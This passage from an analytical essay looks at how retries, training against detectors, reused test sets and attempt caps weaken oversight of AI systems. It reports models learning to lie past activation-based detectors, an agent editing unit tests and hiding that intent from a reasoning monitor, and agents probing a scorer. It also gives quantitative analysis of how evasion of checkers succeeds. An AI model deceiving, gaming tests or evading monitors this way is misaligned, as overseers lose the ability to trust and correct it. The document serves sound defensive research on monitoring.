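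The starting chance may also be much lower than 10%. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. Passing three independent tests, each with the original 90% accuracy, would raise the chance of alignment from 1% to 88%. But finding a model that passes all three would take about 121 training runs, which no developer could afford for the largest models.

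Another objection is that the distribution of models a developer starts with is not special. Ordinary training already rewards many things that correlate with alignment, and adding the test to those rewards may improve the odds that a model is aligned by more than it weakens the test as evidence. The product of the odds before the test and the test's likelihood ratio is still what matters.

If training against the test made it uninformative but raised the share of aligned models to 60%, that would beat the 50% from discarding models that fail, and it would take one run instead of five or six. If the test kept a likelihood ratio of 3, training would beat discarding as long as more than 25% of the trained models were aligned. The disagreement is therefore about how training changes the share of aligned models and the test's likelihood ratio, which only experiments can settle.

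### Experiments with training against a detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained language models with up to 8 billion parameters on about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. Their lie detector used the model's internal activity to flag answers that looked deceptive. Simulated labellers preferred a lie to the truth about 73% of the time if the detector missed the lie and 5% if it caught it. A model could therefore earn a high reward by being honest, or a higher one by lying undetected.

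They compared two training methods. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. With DPO, the model learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and gets no feedback on its own attempts. The table shows three of the trained models.

| Method | Lies the detector caught in the original data | Answers that were deceptive after training |
|---|---|---|
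| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to more than 85% of the model's answers once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies, and nearly all the deceptive answers got past the detector used in training. With DPO, deception increased gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detector accuracies. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, because a GRPO model learns which of its own lies succeed.

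A stronger penalty on KL divergence from an honest starting model also reduced deception. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers deceptive and undetected. The penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90% of lies.

The detector's threshold could determine which outcome a developer gets. Accepting false alarms on 1% of honest answers instead of 0.1% raised the share of lies caught from about 68% to 91%, enough to cross the tipping point in these experiments. The tipping point probably depends on the data, and Cundy and Gleave used a single dataset and simplified labellers. They expect larger models to learn from fewer successful lies, which would make evasion more likely. But such detectors also tend to work better on larger models, so the net effect of size is unclear.

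In the 2025 OpenAI study *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues compared resampling with training directly against a monitor. They rewarded a coding agent for passing unit tests in an environment where it could cheat by changing the tests. A second model, GPT-4o, read the agent's written reasoning and flagged signs of cheating. To measure actual cheating, the researchers restored the original tests and ran them again.

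Without a penalty for flagged reasoning, the agent cheated more as training went on, but it stated its intentions openly and the monitor caught nearly all of the cheating. With the penalty, the agent wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less. It still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell almost to zero.

In the comparison with resampling, each agent could try up to 32 times, stopping when the monitor accepted an attempt. Early in training, the penalized agent did better, with more genuine solutions and no more accepted cheating than the unpenalized one. After about a quarter of the training, accepted cheating rose quickly for the penalized agent but stayed low for the unpenalized one. The unpenalized agent often failed to produce any acceptable attempt, and by the middle of training it frequently used all 32.

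These results support the case for discarding, but resampling kept accepted cheating low partly by returning nothing on many tasks, which a developer may be unwilling to accept. A limited amount of training against the monitor was also better than none, though the researchers could tell when to stop only because they had an independent measure of cheating. Because the cheating was simple, the monitor might have held up better if it had been given the agent's actions as well as its reasoning.

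With 32 attempts, resampling can make any kind of undetected cheating at most 32 times as common as it is in a single attempt. Training has no such limit, because each update changes the distribution that the next attempts come from.

### Using the same test set again and again

The bound can stop applying even if a developer never trains on the test. Most developers don't pick their next idea at random but try something similar to what has scored well so far, so information about the test influences which candidates they try.

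The effect is easiest to measure when the checker is a fixed set of questions. A model's score on N questions differs from its true accuracy by chance. If a developer chooses k models before seeing any scores, then with probability 1 − δ every score is within

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2N )

of the true accuracy. With 10,000 questions and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. The number of models hardly matters because it enters through its logarithm.

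*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) shows that when later candidates depend on earlier results and the tester reports ordinary averages, the number of questions needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidates rather than to its logarithm. A single round of adjustment is enough to cause this.

For example, a developer might submit lists of random answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions, so every list has a true accuracy of 50%. The developer could then keep the list with the highest score, or reverse every list that scored below 50% and combine all the lists by majority vote.

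| Lists submitted | Score of the best single list | Score of the combined list |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% |

The combined list is still no better than guessing on new questions. Each score gives a little information about the correct answers, and the vote combines this information.

The difference comes from how many candidates the search could produce. In plain resampling, the search continues only after a rejection, so k attempts involve at most k candidates. If the searcher can respond differently to a yes and a no, k verdicts can lead to as many as 2^k different candidates, and a guarantee has to cover all of them. Replacing k with 2^k in the formula gives a margin of about 19 points for 1,000 rounds on 10,000 questions, compared with 2.3 without adaptation. A program that revises its code after every failed test is an example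 of this second case.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) reduces the number of possible feedback histories in machine-learning competitions by giving participants less feedback. Its method reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With ordinary scoring, the worst-case error grows as the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes it ten times as large. With the Ladder, the error grows roughly as the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, so the same change increases it by about a quarter.

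The worst case assumes a participant who tries to exploit the scores, and ordinary participants may do little harm. When Blum and Hardt applied their method to submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the rankings did not differ significantly from the original ones. But Dwork and colleagues note that final tests on fresh data in Kaggle competitions have often revealed significant overfitting to the reused test set.

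Adding random noise to the reported scores also helps. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with a fast and simple method, the number of questions then needs to grow only roughly as the square root of the number of candidates. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) goes further with a method that compares each candidate's score on the public training data with its score on the hidden test, and reveals new information about the hidden test only when the two differ noticeably. This method can check an enormous number of candidates as long as the number that overfit stays within a small limit.

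### Choosing which score to publish

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, shows how repeated attempts can affect a score that many people rely on. Visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site had let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

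Publishing the best of several ratings inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 equal versions will appear about 20 points better than it is. When the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is real, and choosing the best one is a normal part of development. Readers who don't know about the other 26 ratings can't tell how much of the published one is luck.

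Companies that took part in more comparisons also received more data about what the site's visitors ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The improvement was on questions like the Arena's and may not carry over to other uses.

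Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same ranking, as the paper discloses. The researchers recommend that the site permanently publish every result, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. With three equally good versions and the same random error, the highest rating would be only about 8 points too high.

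## How much protection does oversight get from making evasion expensive?

A checker that sometimes accepts faulty work can still discourage evasion if getting a fault accepted takes more effort than it is worth. This protection depends on several conditions that are hard to confirm. It is also weak compared with the protection an overseer gets when someone notices the failed attempts.

### The argument from expense

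The argument runs as follows.

1. Acceptable work usually passes the check.
2. Faulty work rarely passes.
3. Whoever resubmits rejected work pays for every attempt.
4. Getting faulty work accepted therefore costs many times more than doing the work properly.

If acceptable work passes 80% of the time and faulty work passes 1% of the time, acceptable work takes 1.25 attempts on average and faulty work takes 100. Evasion then takes 80 times as many attempts.

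Whether evasion is worthwhile depends on the number of extra attempts it takes, here 98.75, rather than on that ratio. Those attempts cost $4.94 at five cents each and about $4,940 at $50 each. The same checker could therefore deter evasion on long engineering tasks but do almost nothing to prevent it in short pieces of text. Both amounts shrink as the price per attempt falls.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) applies a version of this argument to people who try to misuse an AI assistant. The developer measures how much time they would need to find holes in the safeguards, then asks whether that effort would deter them. To answer this, the developer estimates the risk of harm if nobody released the assistant, taking into account how much time novices would be willing to spend, and then the risk with the assistant and its safeguards in place. The difference is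 the harm that the release adds.

In December 2025, the UK government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the institute had needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours for a later generation. The time required rose roughly 40-fold, but every system the institute tested remained vulnerable. Several hours of work may deter a casual user but probably not someone prepared to spend a week.

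### When the price doesn't apply

The gap between 80% and 1% has to hold for the system in use, where a checker can do much worse than in testing. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on models prompted to lie and on 13 models they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that used a model's internal activity or its word probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models.

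A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers misses 29% of lies, so a lie needs 3.4 attempts on average to get through. At 0.65, it misses 69%, and a lie needs 1.4 attempts. One of the three detectors still scored 0.85 when the model was prompted, rather than trained, to keep one of the same secrets, so training probably caused much of that detector's decline. A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning.

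The estimate of 100 attempts also assumes that every attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing. Suppose instead that 1% of the possible faults always pass and the rest never do. Someone who needs one particular fault accepted will then either succeed on the first attempt or never succeed. Someone who would settle for any fault needs about 100 attempts to find one that passes, and can then reuse it. Over 100 passes, that averages about two attempts per pass. An overseer might spot the repetition by comparing accepted outputs, but not by looking only at rejections.

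Training on the checker's verdicts can remove most of the extra cost of evasion. If it raises the pass rate of faulty work from 1% to 50%, evasion takes two attempts on average and costs only 1.6 times as much as acceptable work. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) list training against a monitor as one way a model's written reasoning becomes less useful to overseers. They propose a further round of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This round uses no monitor, so the model has no verdicts to learn from. It made the reasoning easier to monitor in all three kinds of degraded model they tried, including one that had been trained against a monitor, so some of the damage may be reversible.

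Finally, expense deters evasion only if it matters to whoever bears it. A person who tries to misuse an assistant spends their own time. An AI agent usually runs on somebody else's account, and it may not count that person's money as a cost. A spending limit still stops such an agent by capping the number of attempts, but the expense gives it no reason to stop sooner.

### When somebody notices the failures

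Rejected attempts can protect an overseer even if they cost the evader nothing. Let e be the probability that a faulty attempt passes, and r the probability that somebody notices a faulty attempt after the checker rejects it. An attempt succeeds with probability e and leads to discovery with probability (1 − e)r. Otherwise the system tries again from the same position. Only success or discovery ends the search, so

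P(evasion succeeds before notice) = e / (e + (1 − e)r)

| Rejected attempts noticed (r) | Success if e = 10% | Success if e = 1% | Success if e = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 5% | 69% | 17% | 2% |
| 20% | 36% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |

If nobody notices rejections, evasion always succeeds eventually, however strict the checker is. Making each attempt ten times as expensive doesn't stop an evader who is willing to bear the expense. If each attempt has a chance e = 1% of passing and each rejection has a chance r = 5% of being noticed, the evader has a 17% chance of passing before being noticed. The odds of success are e/(1 − e) divided by r, so noticing ten times as many rejections helps about as much as making the checker ten times stricter. When rejections are already logged, reviewing more of them is likely to be easier than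 making the checker stricter.

The largest omission from this simple model is honest work, which also gets rejected. At a pass rate of 80%, 100,000 honest tasks produce 25,000 rejections. Suppose one evader is hidden among these tasks, and that reviewers recognise every faulty attempt they see but also raise a false alarm on 1% of the honest rejections. The table uses the earlier figure of $25 for a ten-minute review.

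| Rejections reviewed | Cost of reviews | False alarms | Chance of catching the evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $31,250 | about 13 | 83% |
| 50% | $312,500 | 125 | 98% |

The first $31,250 buys most of the protection. Whether another 15 percentage points are worth $281,250 depends on how much harm the evader could do. When half the rejections are reviewed, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, and people who investigate that many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

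The model also assumes that reviewers notice immediately. If a system makes one attempt per minute and reviewers read the log after eight hours, it will have made 480 attempts. At e = 1%, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 99%. Pausing the system after a rejection prevents this, but it also delays honest work.

The search also has to end when an operator notices a faulty attempt, because restarting the system gives it a new series of attempts. Even a small chance of success adds up across many systems. If 1,000 separate evaders each have a 2% chance, about 20 will succeed.

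### Caps and logs

A cap on attempts limits evasion even if nobody reads the log. The table shows the effect of different caps, assuming attempts are independent and acceptable work passes 80% of the time.

| Attempts allowed | Honest tasks left unfinished | Evasion succeeds if e = 1% | Evasion succeeds if e = 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5% | 61% |
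| 20 | almost none | 18% | 98% |

A cap of three attempts looks like a good compromise here, but only because honest work usually passes. If honest attempts passed 20% of the time, the same cap would leave 51% of honest tasks unfinished.

The 17% in the last column comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent. In its auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look harmful. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions and misses 17% of "overeager" ones, where the agent goes beyond what the user wanted.

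According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a software user's personal site, the mode pauses after three consecutive blocks or 20 in a session, and a person then has to approve each action. Since September 2026, it has also not retried actions that the classifier declined. If retries were independent, allowing three attempts instead of one would raise the miss rate from 17% to 43%. The real difference is probably smaller, because a classifier tends to classify similar actions the same way.

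At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent doing legitimate work would take about 5,000 actions on average to be blocked 20 times, so that limit should rarely interrupt anyone. Three false blocks in a row would be extremely rare if the errors were independent. But a classifier that wrongly blocks a legitimate action once may well block it on every retry, and then only a person can let it through.

People cannot replace the checker by reviewing every action themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) explains that approving every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic's documentation describes a more selective approach, in which users review the actions the classifier denied and add a human checkpoint before the agent sends code to a shared project.

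A cap on attempts works only if the overseer logs and counts them by task across all copies and sessions. If 100 copies of a system each get three attempts at the same task, they have 300 between them, and at e = 1% there is a 95% chance that at least one will pass. Such a log also keeps a longer record of honest users' unfinished work, which they may not want anyone to store or read.

### A check outside the loop

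The effect of adding a second check depends on whether the system can try again after failing it. Suppose the first check accepts 1% of faulty outputs and the second accepts 10%, with independent errors. If the system can resubmit until both accept, evasion takes 1,000 attempts on average instead of 100, but it eventually succeeds. If the second check runs only once, on the output the first has accepted, and a rejection stops the work, evasion succeeds 10% of the time, and a stricter first check would not lower that rate.

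A held-back check works only if failing it leads to something other than another attempt. If the operator sends failed work back for revision, the check becomes part of the retry loop. Even if the operator never does this, each decision based on the check reveals a little about it, as with the reused test sets described earlier, so the check needs replacing from time to time.

The two checks also need to make different mistakes, because correlated checks protect much less than independent ones. A held-back check may therefore add little protection if it uses the same model as the first with slightly different instructions.

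This protection also burdens honest work. If the held-back check wrongly rejects 5% of acceptable outputs, a person has to review those outputs or they go to waste. Developers also have to give up using the check's results to improve the system, which is a real loss if it is the best check they have.

### How much to tell the system

Scores and explanations can help an agent evade a checker as well as do honest work. Agents may also look for this information themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in a July 2026 security incident seemed mainly motivated by wanting to understand how an automated scorer worked.

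Withholding explanations slows honest work more when that work often fails. If it passes 80% of the time at first and an explanation raises the pass rate on later attempts to 95%, the average number of attempts falls only from 1.25 to 1.21, so the explanation is hardly worth giving. If it passes 20% of the time at first and an explanation raises the later rate to 80%, the average falls from five attempts to two, so withholding the explanation more than doubles the attempts needed.

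Developers can partly avoid this choice by separating the two kinds of check. Ordinary tests of whether a program works can return full error messages, while a monitor for hidden faults returns only a yes or no. This helps less when both would detect the same flaw.

### Estimating a pass rate close to zero

Every calculation above needs a value for e, and a good checker makes e hard to measure. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, a test that is too small will almost always find no cases, whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

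Tests that draw only one or a few outputs per prompt have a similar weakness. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that repeated sampling eventually produced a harmful output on many more prompts than such tests would suggest. Small changes to a prompt could also shift the estimated probability of a harmful output, so an estimate from one version of a task may not apply to another.

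Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) write in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that measuring a one-in-100,000 event by plain sampling may take about a million samples. They add that such rare events matter because ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages per day, so a one-in-a-million failure could occur thousands of times daily.

The method stops a batch of responses partway through and puts more of the remaining effort into those that seem likely to turn out harmful. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished responses look suspicious. The program replaces the batch with 500 copies drawn from the suspicious responses and 500 drawn from the rest. The suspicious group made up 1% of the original batch, so each of its 500 copies gets a weight of 1% divided by 500, or 0.00002. If 50 of these copies turn out harmful and none of the others do, the estimated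 probability of a harmful response is 50 × 0.00002, or 0.1%.

With plain sampling, the same estimate would have been based on about one harmful response. The 50 cases still give less information than 50 independent ones would, because they grew from only ten beginnings. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average whatever signal the program uses to judge unfinished responses, and that a poor signal only makes it less precise. They take the signal from the model's internal activity, so an outside tester who can't see that activity would need a different signal.

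In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. For each test query, they measure the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it has not yet done so. They then track how the highest of these probabilities rises with the number of queries. Under their law, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries.

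Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The negative natural logarithms of these chances are 13.8 and 9.2, so the value falls by a third with each tenfold increase in queries. If the law holds, it will be 6.1 for 10,000 queries and 4.1 for 100,000, which correspond to chances of about one in 460 and one in 60. The riskiest query in a large deployment can be far more likely to produce the behaviour than any query in the test set.

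Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. That accuracy is useful for deciding whether a risk needs attention, but a factor of ten in e can separate a 17% chance of evasion from a 69% one. Each forecast also relies on only the ten highest probabilities in the test. It assumes that deployment queries resemble the test queries, which is unlikely if the evader adapts to the checker.

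A developer could instead ask how many attempts are safe. Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, treat the number of attempts before the first unsafe output like a survival time in a medical trial. The sampling budget runs out on many prompts before anything unsafe appears, just as some patients are still alive when a trial ends. Some prompts might need around 100 million samples to produce an unsafe output. The method predicts a safe number of attempts for each new prompt and can guarantee with high confidence that the prediction is low enough on, say, 90% of prompts.

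Such a bound would be a natural basis for a cap on attempts, but it holds only on average over prompts. A system that can choose its tasks might concentrate on the 10% of prompts that the bound doesn't cover.

None of these estimates is exact, so developers also have to decide which kind of error they prefer. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that underestimates miss real failures, while overestimates cause false alarms and can misdirect auditors. They compared methods on very small language models for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. One method did better when both errors counted about equally, but another, which tended to overestimate, could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. For a checker that guards against severe harm, the method that overestimates is probably the safer choice.

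Better statistics cannot make up for weak test attempts. If human testers fail 3,000 times in a row, that suggests their pass rate is below 0.1%, but a model could have learned more effective ways to pass during training. Cooney and colleagues warn that testers have less compute and data than the developers of the most advanced models, and less freedom to train models, so their tests may underestimate how hard lies are to detect in deployment. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently. Cooney and colleagues suggest letting testers train models directly against the detectors, but it is unclear how far this can make up for having less compute and data.

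Estimates also go out of date when the model changes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models can reason without writing their reasoning down and how well they can control what their written reasoning shows. Based on these two imperfect measures, the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening in AISI's tests, some faster than the institute expected.

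A developer who replaces a model should therefore measure both pass rates again before relying on the old caps and review rates. If faulty work from the new model passes 5% of the time instead of 1%, and reviewers still notice 5% of rejections, the chance that evasion succeeds before anyone notices rises from 17% to 51%. To bring it back to 17%, reviewers would have to notice about 26% of rejections.
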